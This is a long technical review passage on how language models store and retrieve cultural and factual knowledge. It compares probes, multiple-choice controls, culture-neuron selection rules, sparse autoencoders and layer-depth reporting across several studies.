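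Models can learn to recognize a fact before they can recall it, even without any reversal. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after every pass through the data. The models learned to confirm correct answers before they could produce them, and at some points they confirmed facts well above chance while producing almost none. More exposure usually closed the gap, although it persisted throughout in one small Phi model. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to recognize them mostly remained.

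On this evidence, recognising a fact without being able to produce it is an ordinary stage in learning when a model has seen the fact too few times. Lesser-known mythologies probably contain many such facts. *GhazalBench* (2026) found the same pattern for Persian poetry. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 could almost never complete verses by the classical poet Hafez, yet they picked the right continuation from three options well above chance. Choosing a line takes far less knowledge than writing it out, so the gap can be explained without assuming that something blocks the output.

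### The multiple-choice control

Chelombitko and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. The gap might come from the format, since a probe chooses among ten labels while a free answer can be any name. As a control, they gave the model a list of ten figures that fill the same role, one from each tradition, and asked it to pick the one from a given tradition. They compared the probabilities of the option letters, using five wordings and three orders of the options. Random guessing would be about 10% accurate, as it would for the probe.

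The models chose correctly 67% of the time on average. Since only 26% of their free answers were correct, the researchers conclude that the 41-point difference is lost in generation. The table shows the smallest and largest model in each of the five families for which they compared sizes.

| Model | Probe | Selection | Free answer | Probe minus free answer | Selection minus free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
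| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 20% | 9% | 70 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% | 63 | 49 |
| Phi-4-mini | 83% | 52% | 20% | 63 | 32 |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% | 55 | 55 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 61% | 41% | 27% | 34 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% | 26 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75% | 40% | 12% | 63 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 67% | 24% | 56 | 43 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 77% | 42% | 13% | 64 | 29 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 83% | 83% | 26% | 57 | 57 |

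Phi-4 selects as accurately as the probe classifies but still produces under a third of the names, so the control rules out the ten-option limit as the reason the probe's task was easy.

The selection task controls for format but not for the direction of recall. Because the prompt lists the names, the model can start from "Ilmarinen", recall that he is Finnish and compare this with the question. The probe measures the same step from name to culture. The model doesn't need to know the figures' role either, because all ten share it. The selection task therefore tests recognition, as the probe does, and agreement between the two can't show that the model could have recalled the name unaided.

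Chelombitko and colleagues report that the gap between probe and free answer shrinks as models grow. The table shows that the gap between selection and free answer widens in all five families, because larger models improve faster at choosing a name than at producing one. The 11-point figure for the smallest Llama is unreliable because that model rarely answered with an option letter, but the other families show the same trend. Five of the 18 models score higher on selection than the probe does, by 26 points in Gemma-4-31B. The probe's score therefore isn't a ceiling on what a model can recognise, and a free-answer score just below it isn't a sign of good recall.

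The selection task also gives the best evidence of a pull towards a dominant tradition. When models got Roman entries wrong, they chose the Greek figure with the same role 49% of the time, compared with about 11% if errors were spread evenly. Part of this may be an artefact, because five Roman entries share their name with the Greek one. If both copies stayed among the options, a model that chose "Apollo" could be marked wrong for picking the Greek copy. The average model got about 11 of the 27 Roman entries wrong and chose the Greek figure in about five of those cases, so the five duplicates could account for much of this pattern.

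### Asking in another language

Chelombitko and colleagues also asked the questions in a living language linked to each tradition, such as Finnish, Hindi or Modern Greek, again with five wordings. Average scores were slightly higher in English, at 23% against 19%. Scores on Greek myths were 24 points higher in English than in Modern Greek, and those on Egyptian myths were 18 points higher in English than in Arabic. Scores on Chinese myths were 7 points higher in Chinese, and those on Finnish myths were 6 points higher in Finnish. Mesopotamian myths have no living language, so both sets of questions were in English, but their scores still differed by 4 points. The Finnish advantage is therefore barely larger than the effect of rewording.

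If a model gets an entry right under one English wording, it tends to get it right under another, with an average correlation of 0.57. The correlation between an English wording and one in the other language is 0.29. Counting an entry as correct if most wordings in either language succeeded raised accuracy from 26% to 34%. Asking more often explains only part of the gain. Across 12 models, the right name came up at least once for 50% of entries with five wordings in each language, compared with 45% with ten English wordings.

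The researchers interpret this as one internal representation from which the model reads a different part in each language. They add that a weak grasp of Finnish can't explain the correlations, since a model that can't read Finnish would fail all five Finnish wordings together, which raises the correlation within a language. But the same model could still succeed in English, which lowers the correlation between languages, so poor language skills would produce the gap they observed. The data partly fit this explanation. The gap is largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.44), is between 0.33 and 0.36 in the three Yi models, which were built for English and Chinese, and is smallest in a Gemma model and in Tiny Aya, which was built for many languages (both 0.19). OLMo, trained mainly on English, is an exception at 0.21, so language skill doesn't fully explain the gap.

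The claim of a shared representation is also untested, because the probes used only English sentences. A model may have learned the Finnish smith's name mostly from Finnish text and may retrieve it more easily when the question resembles that text. The advice to ask in two languages holds whichever of these explanations is correct.

### Evidence that models know more than they produce

Other work on factual questions supports the readout account better than the mythology grid does. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states ranks the answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions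 about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 candidate answers to each question.

A linear probe on the states of the question and answer ranked the candidates better than the best output-based score in every comparison, by 40% on average. The advantage ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

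This design avoids two weaknesses of the mythology probe. The candidates are wrong answers to the same question, so the probe has to detect whether an answer is correct, not just where a name comes from. The study also compares the probe with the model's own outputs, including its reply when asked whether an answer is true. Gekhman and colleagues warn that rejecting a wrong answer doesn't show knowledge of the right one. But their probe still receives the answer, so it measures recognition, and we can't tell from the 9% whether the name was anywhere in the states before someone supplied it.

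*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. It counts a fact as encoded only if the model produces it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, yet without written reasoning they failed to answer direct questions about a quarter to a third of the facts. When models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they otherwise couldn't answer, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This is good evidence that models can encode knowledge that doesn't reach their answers.

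Two of their results limit how far this carries over to the mythology study. In the Gemma 3 family, the one-billion-parameter model hadn't encoded 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model still hadn't encoded 23%. Most of the 18 models are small enough for missing knowledge to be common. Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were harder than forward ones to answer freely (74% against 83% for GPT-5) but no harder as multiple choice. They infer that the model has the association in both directions but can't always recall it. This inference has the same weakness as the mythology control, because a listed answer lets the model use the forward direction.

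In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the correct first token of the answer to English questions whose answers had two or more tokens. The models then corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors. Part of this gain comes from information in the hint, since a model told that the Finnish smith's name begins with "Il" could guess the rest. The researchers therefore also gave each question a wrong first token that suited the type of answer and that the model considered about as likely as the correct one. In the four models tested this way, the continuation was more confident after the correct token than after the wrong one in 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. The models do recognise some correct beginnings that they wouldn't have chosen, though the effect is modest.

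They also found that in 43% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, the correct first token was among the most likely ones that together held 95% of the probability. In those cases, the model arguably had the start of the right answer available but generated a different one. In the other 57%, the output probabilities showed no sign of this. The mythology grid could be divided in the same way.

### Reading the name from the question

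The direct test would look for the correct name in the model's internal states as it processes the question, before it starts to answer. For the question about the Finnish smith god, a researcher would save the state at the question's last token after each layer and check whether it matches "Ilmarinen" more closely than other names.

An ordinary probe can't do this, because a classifier needs several examples of each label and most names occur only once in the grid. One solution is to train a linear map from the state of a question to the state of the matching name in a sentence that contains it. The researcher would train the map on some names and test it on others, so that it couldn't have learned the test answers during training. For each test question, the researcher would rank candidate names by how similar their states are to the map's output.

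The competing candidates have to be other Finnish figures, such as Ukko, Väinämöinen and Lemminkäinen, so that the test depends on the role. The question already says "Finnish", so the model could rank Ilmarinen above Hephaestus and Vulcan from that word alone. The questions that the model answers correctly would check the method. If the map can't find the name in those cases, failing to find it elsewhere isn't reliable evidence that it is absent.

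The wrongly answered questions would then help distinguish the explanations. If Ilmarinen ranks no higher than the other Finnish names at any layer, the model either failed to recall the name or never learned it, and the probe's success on the name is irrelevant. If the name ranks high in the middle layers and then falls, later layers have displaced it, and "suppressed" would be the right word. The unembedding would be the cause only if the name still ranks high after the last layer but the model answers with another name. In the last two cases, a researcher could strengthen the part of the state that points to Ilmarinen and see whether the answer changes.

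A simpler version needs only the logit lens. For every entry that a model got wrong, it would compare the rank of the correct name's first token at each layer with the ranks of the other names from the same tradition. If the correct name rose above the others and then fell back, that would support Chelombitko and colleagues. If its relative rank stayed flat, that would prove little, because the lens misses much of what a middle-layer state contains.

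## Why different methods place culture at different depths

In the mythology study, the lens and patching results mostly fell in the last quarter of each network. Depth varies much more across studies that look for individual neurons tied to culture. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) found such neurons mainly in the upper layers of four models. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) found them mainly in the shallow to middle layers of six models.

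Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference. Yamamoto and colleagues also reran the earlier method on Gemma-3-12B and compared the neurons each method assigned to Chinese culture. The earlier method's neurons clustered in the deeper layers, while those from their own method clustered in the shallow to middle layers.

A neuron here is a unit in the feed-forward part of a layer. It computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, and the result determines how much of one fixed vector the layer adds to the residual stream. Gemma-3-12B has 15,360 neurons in each of its 48 layers.

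### Neurons active for one culture

Namazifard and Galke adapted a method for finding neurons specific to one language. They ran their models on MUREL, a collection they assembled from 69 datasets, with text for six cultures: Danish, German, English-speaking, Persian, Russian and Chinese. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens on which it was active in each culture's text and scaled the six shares to add up to 1. They then computed the entropy of these shares p:

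H = −Σ p log p

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of the tokens in the Chinese text and on 2% in each of the other five texts. Scaled to sum to 1, these shares become 0.75 for Chinese and 0.05 for each of the others, and their entropy is 0.96. A neuron that is equally active in all six texts has the maximum entropy, 1.79. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

This rule excludes neurons that help a model recall customs from every country, because such neurons have high entropy. Namazifard and Galke report that no neuron was specific to culture in all six cases and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific, but the selection rule nearly guarantees that no neuron will qualify in all six.

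Language is a further problem, because a neuron that is active mainly on Chinese cultural texts may simply respond to Chinese. Namazifard and Galke therefore applied the entropy rule to Wikipedia articles in the six languages and removed the neurons it selected from the set of culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, which they call "pure". But MUREL includes slang, poetry and dialect, which are rare in Wikipedia, so a neuron that responds to colloquial German could be mistaken for one that responds to German culture.

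### Neurons that the answer depends on

Yamamoto and colleagues instead scored each neuron by its effect on the model's answer to a question:

score = n × ∂P/∂n

Here n is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the right answer. If n is 2 and P rises by 0.01 for each unit of n, the score is 0.02, so setting the neuron to zero should lower P by about two percentage points. The estimate assumes that P changes linearly with n, but it needs only one run per question. Testing the neurons in Gemma-3-12B one at a time would take over a million runs.

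The researchers took each neuron's highest score across the tokens of a question and added up these scores over 12,701 multiple-choice items about food, sport and work from BLEnD. To remove neurons that only help with the format, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same item with the question deleted. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on short reading exercises whose answer is a country named in the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the neurons selected without this second filter cut accuracy on such exercises from 100% to 0%, compared with 96% when they used the filter.

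Yamamoto and colleagues selected 8,087 neurons in Gemma-3-12B, including a few from the attention parts. Nearly half are in the feed-forward parts of seven layers, layer 7 and layers 9 to 14 (depths of 0.15 to 0.29). This type of score does not always favour shallow layers. Yamamoto and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues (2022) used a similar score on BERT, an older language model, and found the neurons for factual recall in deep layers.

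### Removing the neurons

Both teams tested their neurons by setting them to zero. Yamamoto and colleagues removed fewer than 1% of each model's neurons and compared the loss with the loss from removing the same number at random. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the six models.

| Benchmark | Gemma-3-12B, intact | Culture neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Culture neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
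|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, three new topics | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
| CulturalBench | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| NormAd, on etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| CommonsenseQA, general knowledge | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |

Qwen3-14B had the largest drop on BLEnD, falling 30 points from 66.0% to 35.8%. Random guessing would score 25%. Some loss on BLEnD was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the neurons for their effect on BLEnD answers. The losses on other topics and benchmarks are better evidence that the neurons contribute to cultural knowledge in general. In Llama, however, accuracy on CommonsenseQA also fell by 25 points. Some CommonsenseQA questions concern particular countries, but a loss this large suggests that many of Llama's "culture" neurons have other uses.

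A training experiment on Gemma supports locating culture in shallow layers, though not conclusively. Yamamoto and colleagues trained the model on two tasks unrelated to culture, changing only about 10% of its parameters. Changing the parts with the most culture neurons lowered its scores on cultural questions, while changing parts with none had little effect. But the first group consisted entirely of feed-forward parts and the second mostly of attention parts, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Also, at a lower learning rate, neither change lowered the cultural scores.

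Namazifard and Galke removed neurons and measured the effect on perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, using held-out MUREL passages. Removing one culture's neurons mainly raised perplexity on that culture's text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons accounted for about 76% of the increase. These neurons therefore help the model predict such text, including its vocabulary and style, but the test doesn't show that the model needs them to answer questions about customs.

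Yamamoto and colleagues' rerun casts doubt on the pure neurons. Removing them from Gemma-3-12B hardly changed perplexity, and removing either these or the full sets of language and culture neurons had no noticeable effect on answers to cultural questions. They suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons respond to language. Their test has weaknesses too. They used the instruction-tuned version of the model, whereas the original study used the base version. They also asked the cultural questions in English, the language where removing the neurons had the smallest effect. Only 60 pure neurons remained for Danish and 80 for German, compared with 2,462 for Chinese.

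### Averaging over tokens

Yamamoto and colleagues also ran a check that may explain part of the disagreement. They kept the model, questions and filters the same but averaged each neuron's score over a question's tokens instead of taking the highest. This selected neurons mainly in very shallow and very deep layers. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy on BLEnD from 64.2% to 59.5%, while removing the originally selected neurons lowered it to 37.9%.

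The entropy method also averages, because it uses the share of tokens on which a neuron is active. Only a few tokens in the cafeteria question concern Ethiopia or food, so a neuron that matters only at those tokens has a high maximum but a low average. A neuron that responds to the language or format of a text can be active throughout. Averaging may therefore partly explain the upper-layer result, although Yamamoto and colleagues did not test this by changing the entropy method itself.

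### Five selection rules on the same pictures

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, compared selection rules in models that answer questions about images. Their questions came from CVQA, a benchmark of pictures from many countries, and they used its English translations to hold language constant. In each model, they removed 1% of the feed-forward neurons, chosen at random or by one of four rules:

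- how often the neuron is active for a culture;
- how low its entropy is across cultures, among neurons that are active often enough;
- how far its activity for a culture differs from its average over all cultures;
- the gap between the culture for which it is most active and the runner-up.

The last two rules can give very different results. A neuron might be active on 30% of tokens for Ethiopia, 28% for Kenya and 2% for everywhere else. Its rate for Ethiopia is then far above its average, but the gap between Ethiopia and Kenya is only two points.

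In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the neurons chosen by the gap rule lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the matching culture and by 0.6 points on other cultures. Removing the neurons chosen by the entropy rule raised accuracy by about 0.6 points on both the matching culture and the others. In LLaVA-v1.6, removing the entropy rule's neurons lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on both. With language held constant, low entropy was therefore a poor way to identify neurons that matter specifically for one culture.

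The rules also favour different layers. Of LLaVA's 32 layers, the entropy rule selected most neurons from the earliest and latest and few from layers 21 to 27. The rule based on distance from the average favoured layers 15 to 24, and the gap rule took relatively more from layers 0 to 6. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the selected neurons generally clustered in the first layer and in layers 6 to 8 of 28, though the gap rule also spread them fairly evenly over the later layers. The paper's introduction places the neurons in mid-to-late layers, but its results summary places them in early to mid layers, perhaps because no single description fits all the rules and models.

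### Names early, cuisine late

Neurons show what one layer adds to the residual stream, whereas the sparse autoencoders in the studies of culture read the stream itself. An autoencoder component that detects Indian cooking at layer 35 may therefore be reading information that was already in the stream at layer 20.

Khanuja and colleagues ranked these components by their mutual information with the country label. This rule favours any component that identifies a country, whether it detects the country's name or its food. In Gemma-2-9B, components in layers 0 to 15 mostly detected words such as "Indian" and "American", while those in layers 33 to 41 responded to French cuisine, Japanese governance or sanctions on Russia. One at layer 38 responded to olives and olive oil, and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. These descriptions are approximate because they come from automated summaries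 of each component. Statements that name their country also shift the selection towards the first layers, as they did in Gemma-2-2B.

In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) gave a component a high score if it was more active for one culture than for the other 13 and became more active when a question named that culture. The questions came from BLEnD, NormAd and two international opinion surveys.

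They then removed each culture's ten highest-scoring components at one layer at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell furthest at layer 23 of 42, from 57% to 31%, which is close to guessing among four options. Removing components at layers 0 to 10 or 35 to 40 had little effect. Removing random components also had little effect, but this is a weak control because most components are inactive on any given text. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same procedure had the largest effect at layer 4 of 32.

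Zou and colleagues call the most damaging layer a "semantic bottleneck" for cultural knowledge. Layer 4 seems early for that in Llama, and the second criterion suggests that components that become active when a question names a country may simply be detecting the name. If the model loses the word "Ethiopia" at layer 4, it can't identify which country's school lunch the question is about.

Another analysis in the paper gives a later depth. It compared the components selected for the same culture from ordinary questions and from fill-in-the-blank sentences. In the early layers, the two sets overlapped less than in a baseline that compared different cultures. This reversed at about layer 19, and by the final layers the two formats shared about a quarter of their top components. The paper doesn't name the model used in this analysis, but the number of components matches the autoencoders used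 for Llama. If it is Llama, removing the same components hurts most at layer 4, while culture begins to outweigh format at about layer 19.

### Comparing the depths

The table adds earlier results from probes, the logit lens, verbalisers and attention blocking.

| Method | What it measures | Model | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation entropy, Namazifard and Galke | Neurons active mainly on one culture's text | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and two others | Upper layers, with a second peak near the bottom in Llama-2 |
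| Gradient score, highest token, Yamamoto and colleagues | Neurons that raise the probability of the right answer | Gemma-3-12B | Most neurons at 0.15–0.29 |
| Gradient score, average over tokens, Yamamoto and colleagues | The same, averaged over the question | Gemma-3-12B | Very shallow and very deep |
| Distance from average activity, Zhao and colleagues | Neurons unusually active or inactive for a culture | LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.47–0.75 |
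| Gap to the runner-up, Zhao and colleagues | Neurons with one clearly preferred culture | LLaVA-v1.6 | Relatively more at 0–0.19 |
| Mutual information, Khanuja and colleagues | Components that identify the country | Gemma-2-9B | Names at 0–0.36, cuisine and institutions at 0.79–0.98 |
| Removing components, Zou and colleagues | Where losing ten components hurts answers most | Gemma-2-9B; Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55; 0.13 |
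| Linear probe, Khanuja and colleagues | Where the country is easiest to decode | Gemma-2-9B | Peak at 0.95, but well above chance throughout |
| Logit lens, Chelombitko and colleagues | Where the right name starts to rank first | 18 models | 0.88–0.97 |
| Verbaliser, CulTrace | Where descriptions first name the culture | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 for China, 0.68 for Algeria |
| Blocking attention, Arif and colleagues | Where the answer draws on a norm stated in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B; Gemma-3-12B | 0.38–0.47; 0.38–0.48 |

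Most of these depths can be correct at the same time. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe peaks at a depth of 0.95, while removing components does the most damage at 0.55. The residual stream can still contain information about the country after the model has used it, so a late probe peak is weak evidence of when the model needed that information. The logit lens detects a name the model is about to output, whereas Arif and colleagues tracked a sentence supplied in the prompt. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) similarly looks for the attention heads that activate cultural knowledge rather than where the model stores it, and suggests that heads retrieve what feed-forward parts encode. If so, a study of heads and a study of neurons could report different layers for the same model without contradicting each other.

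The entropy and gradient results conflict only if "culture neuron" means the same thing in both. A model could have neurons in its upper layers for producing text typical of Chinese writers, and others lower down for recalling what people in China eat. But the two teams disagree about whether the pure neurons matter. Namazifard and Galke found that removing them made Gemma-3-12B worse at predicting the matching culture's text. Yamamoto and colleagues did not reproduce this. The difference between Zou and colleagues' results for Gemma and Llama also needs an explanation, since they used the same questions and procedure for both models.

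To test the neuron dispute directly, a researcher could apply both scores to the same English questions about the same countries, remove the same number of neurons selected by each score, and measure perplexity and accuracy. If the entropy score still selected neurons in the upper layers, but removing them did not affect the answers, the scoring rule would be the cause. If it selected neurons in lower layers instead, the mixture of languages in the original texts would be a more likely cause.

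### Reporting a depth

Reporting results for every layer is more useful than reporting a single layer. The LLaVA neurons chosen by entropy lie at both ends of the network, so their average depth would be in the middle. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) compares how much the active neurons overlap between cultural questions, but only in the middle layers, which it selected because earlier work links them to understanding meaning. Its result can't show whether the middle layers differ from the others.

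Neuron studies should plot both the number of selected neurons and their effect across layers, because a layer with many selected neurons may matter less than a layer with a few important ones. Researchers could measure the effect by removing the selected neurons from one band of layers at a time. The right control would be to remove the same number of random neurons from the same band, since damage to early layers may disrupt a model more than damage to late ones.

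Researchers who report a normalised depth should also give the number of layers and say whether they number the first layer 0 or 1, since this shifts the depth by 0.06 in a 16-layer model. They should also state how they combined scores across tokens, because changing only this moved the neurons Yamamoto and colleagues found from one part of the network to another.

Studies should apply at least two methods to the same items in the same model, preferably one that measures what can be decoded and one that changes the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the word "localisation" for both kinds of method, which makes it easy to mistake a difference in method for a difference between models.

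## Whether the order of layers shows stages of processing

The depths that different methods report don't line up into one sequence, but a single method applied at every layer does produce one. From CulTrace's descriptions, Yu and colleagues conclude that models first engage with the topic of a question, then settle on the culture and finally narrow down the answer. They call this a "consistent staged trajectory".

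For this to describe how a model works, the three steps have to be *processing stages*, meaning steps that the model carries out in a range of layers and on which later steps depend. The descriptions show only the order in which the topic, the country and the answer turn up in a verbaliser's sentences. Getting from that order to stages takes four assumptions:

- The verbaliser detects topics, countries and answers equally well.
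- An order that holds on average also holds within single questions.
- Each later step needs the earlier one.
- What the verbaliser writes comes from the model under study.

### How easily each kind of content can be read

Yu and colleagues' instructions for labelling the descriptions require a much closer match for the answer than for the topic. A description gets the topic label if it matches the broad subject area, so a player's decision to retire counts for a question about a sports commentator. The answer label requires the specific item, so "a traditional Ethiopian dish" does not count when the model answered "injera". Because a description that names injera is also about food, the answer can hardly ever appear before the topic, whatever the model does.

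The answer label is also the least reliable of the three. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 descriptions and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.93 for the topic, 0.86 for the culture and 0.48 for the answer.

The number of possible labels also differs, since the two datasets cover five or six topics and ten countries but far more answers. Li and Subramani (2025) faced the same problem in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, where they probed 25 models for two properties of words. Their probes could identify inflection, such as plural or past tense, at every layer, but identified the word itself less accurately with depth. Li and Subramani suggest that models keep grammatical features and move away from word identity. They also note that there are far more words than inflections and that rare words account for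 many of the errors, so the difficulty of the task could explain part of the gap.

A small example shows how unequal readability creates an order. Suppose the topic, the country and the answer all grow in strength at the same rate, from 0.05 at layer 1 to 1 at layer 20. The verbaliser mentions the topic with a probability equal to its strength, the country with half the topic's probability, and the answer with 0.4 times the topic's probability.

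| Content | Chance of a mention at layer 8 | Chance at layer 20 | First layer to reach 20% | First layer to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 40% | 100% | 4 | 8 |
| Country | 20% | 50% | 8 | 16 |
| Answer | 16% | 40% | 10 | 20 |

With a threshold of 40%, a researcher would report a topic stage at layer 8, a culture stage at layer 16 and an answer stage at layer 20, even though the three signals are identical. Halving the threshold helps to expose the artefact, because it cuts the gap between topic and country from eight layers to four. If the country signal really started eight layers after the topic signal and both were equally readable, the gap would be eight layers at either threshold.

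The verbaliser could also produce the order "broad, then specific" itself. Dingeto tested natural language autoencoders and found that their descriptions depend mostly on the general subject of a hidden state and little on specific claims. A verbaliser may therefore write about snacks when the signal is faint and about Korean snacks when it is stronger. The signal does grow stronger with depth at the tokens that CulTrace reads, because attention has to bring it there from the question. Topic, country and answer could then arrive at those tokens together and still appear in the descriptions one after another.

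In CulTrace's favour, Yu and colleagues tested their verbalisers on general facts, such as a country's currency, and found that accuracy varied by less than 0.03 across the layers of each model. That suggests the verbalisers work about equally well at every depth, but the check used the tokens of a sentence that contained the relevant words, and Li and colleagues showed that a model can do well on this kind of task from the text alone. The check also doesn't compare topics with countries or answers, and the order depends on that comparison.

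### An average order that few questions follow

Yu and colleagues published one full trace for a cultural question. They asked Llama-3.1-8B about the most common snacks at shopping malls in South Korea, and it answered "hotteok", a filled pancake. The trace lists the even-numbered layers. Layer 6 is about a "cultural phenomenon", with no mention of food. Layers 8 to 14 are about snacks, soon specifically Japanese ones, and Korea first appears at layer 18.

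| Content | First layer | Mean of all layers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Snacks | 8 | 19 |
| South Korea | 18 | 23 |
| A particular Korean snack | 18 | 20 |

The topic comes before the country when they are ordered by first mention, but the country and a candidate answer (Korean fried chicken) first appear in the same sentence. The answer comes before the country when they are ordered by mean position, because the verbaliser's text still mentions Korea long after it stops naming snacks. The order therefore depends on the measure used, even within one question. Yu and colleagues use mean position to compare topic, culture and answer, and first mention to compare countries.

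Averaging over questions adds a further problem. The next table gives invented first layers for five questions.

| Question | Topic | Country | Answer | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 10 | Country, topic, answer |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 12 | Country, topic, answer |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 11 | Topic, answer, country |
| 4 | 9 | 14 | 13 | Topic, answer, country |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 24 | Topic, country, answer |
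| Mean | 8.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | Topic, country, answer |

Only question 5 follows the average order. A researcher who published only the bottom row would describe a sequence that does not hold for the other four questions. Reporting the share of questions that follow the average order would show this, and the share can be calculated from the same traces.

### The dispute over BERT

Researchers had much the same argument about BERT, which Google released in 2018. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether its layers follow the steps of older language-processing software, which labelled parts of speech, then worked out the grammar, and only then dealt with meaning. They trained a series of probes for each task. The first probe saw only the word vectors, and each later one saw one more layer than the one before. They then summarised each task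 by its expected layer:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here Δ(ℓ) is the gain in the probe's score from adding layer ℓ. If the score rises by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the expected layer is (6 × 2 + 2 × 10) / 8 = 4, although adding layer 4 did not raise the score.

The tasks followed the traditional order of parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But when Tenney and colleagues looked at single sentences, they found that BERT often departed from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". A later step had corrected an earlier one, which a strict pipeline doesn't allow.

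Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the measurements but rejected the interpretation. They suspected that the expected layer depends on how far apart the relevant words are, as well as on the task. When they compared examples of similar length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every length range. But when they used long examples for dependencies and short ones for entities, dependencies seemed to come later. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different orders for the same seven tasks.

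de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found another complication in Dutch. Even within part-of-speech labelling, the information was spread over different parts of the network. They concluded that the pipeline might be less neat than it seems, and that combining layers may be more useful than picking the best one.

Cultural questions differ in similar ways. The country's name may be one token or several, and it may come early or late in the question. Kongmanee showed with the logit lens that such details can affect the layer at which an answer settles. When the relevant document was in the middle of a prompt with many documents, the correct answer reached the top rank at about the usual layer but took many more layers to settle there. A difference in depth between two countries could therefore come from the wording of their questions. *BLEnD*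 largely avoids this by using the same questions for every country, but the CANDLE questions come from different statements for each country.

### Why Algeria or Nepal might appear late

Yu and colleagues report that less-represented cultures take longer to resolve. On the *BLEnD* questions, Azerbaijan and Algeria are the last two of the ten countries to resolve in all three models. The evidence for Nepal is weaker. On the CANDLE questions, Nepal resolves last in Llama, but only 0.3 of a layer after Iran. In Ministral it is seventh of ten, before Indonesia, Iran and Peru.

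Three things could explain why Algeria is first mentioned at a late layer. Llama may need more layers to identify that a question concerns Algeria. It may represent Algeria as early as Spain but more weakly. Or the verbaliser may be worse at detecting Algeria than Spain, even when Llama's states encode both equally well.

The last two can delay the first mention even if nothing changes from layer to layer. Suppose the verbaliser can read a 32-layer model from layer 6 on, and at each layer it has a fixed 50% chance of naming Spain and a fixed 10% chance of naming Algeria. It will first name Spain at layer 7 on average. On the questions where it names Algeria, it will first do so at about layer 13 on average. It will never name Algeria on about 6% of the questions, so the average also depends on how a researcher counts those.

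The published numbers suggest that slowness is not the main cause for Algeria. If Llama merely took longer to reach Algeria, the verbaliser should name it about as reliably as other countries in the layers after its first mention. In Llama's traces, Algeria first appears at layer 21.9 on average, which leaves ten layers. When Yu and colleagues asked the verbaliser directly which culture the model was thinking about, it named Algeria in 6.9% of cases, averaged over all layers. Even if all of those mentions fell in the last ten layers, the rate there would be only 22%. For China, the first mention comes at layer 12.8 on average, and the verbaliser named it in 50.6% of cases. Those two figures are much more consistent with each other, since a country that appeared at layer 13 and stayed would score 59%. The comparison is rough because the first mentions come from a more general question to the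 verbaliser, but the gap for Algeria is large.

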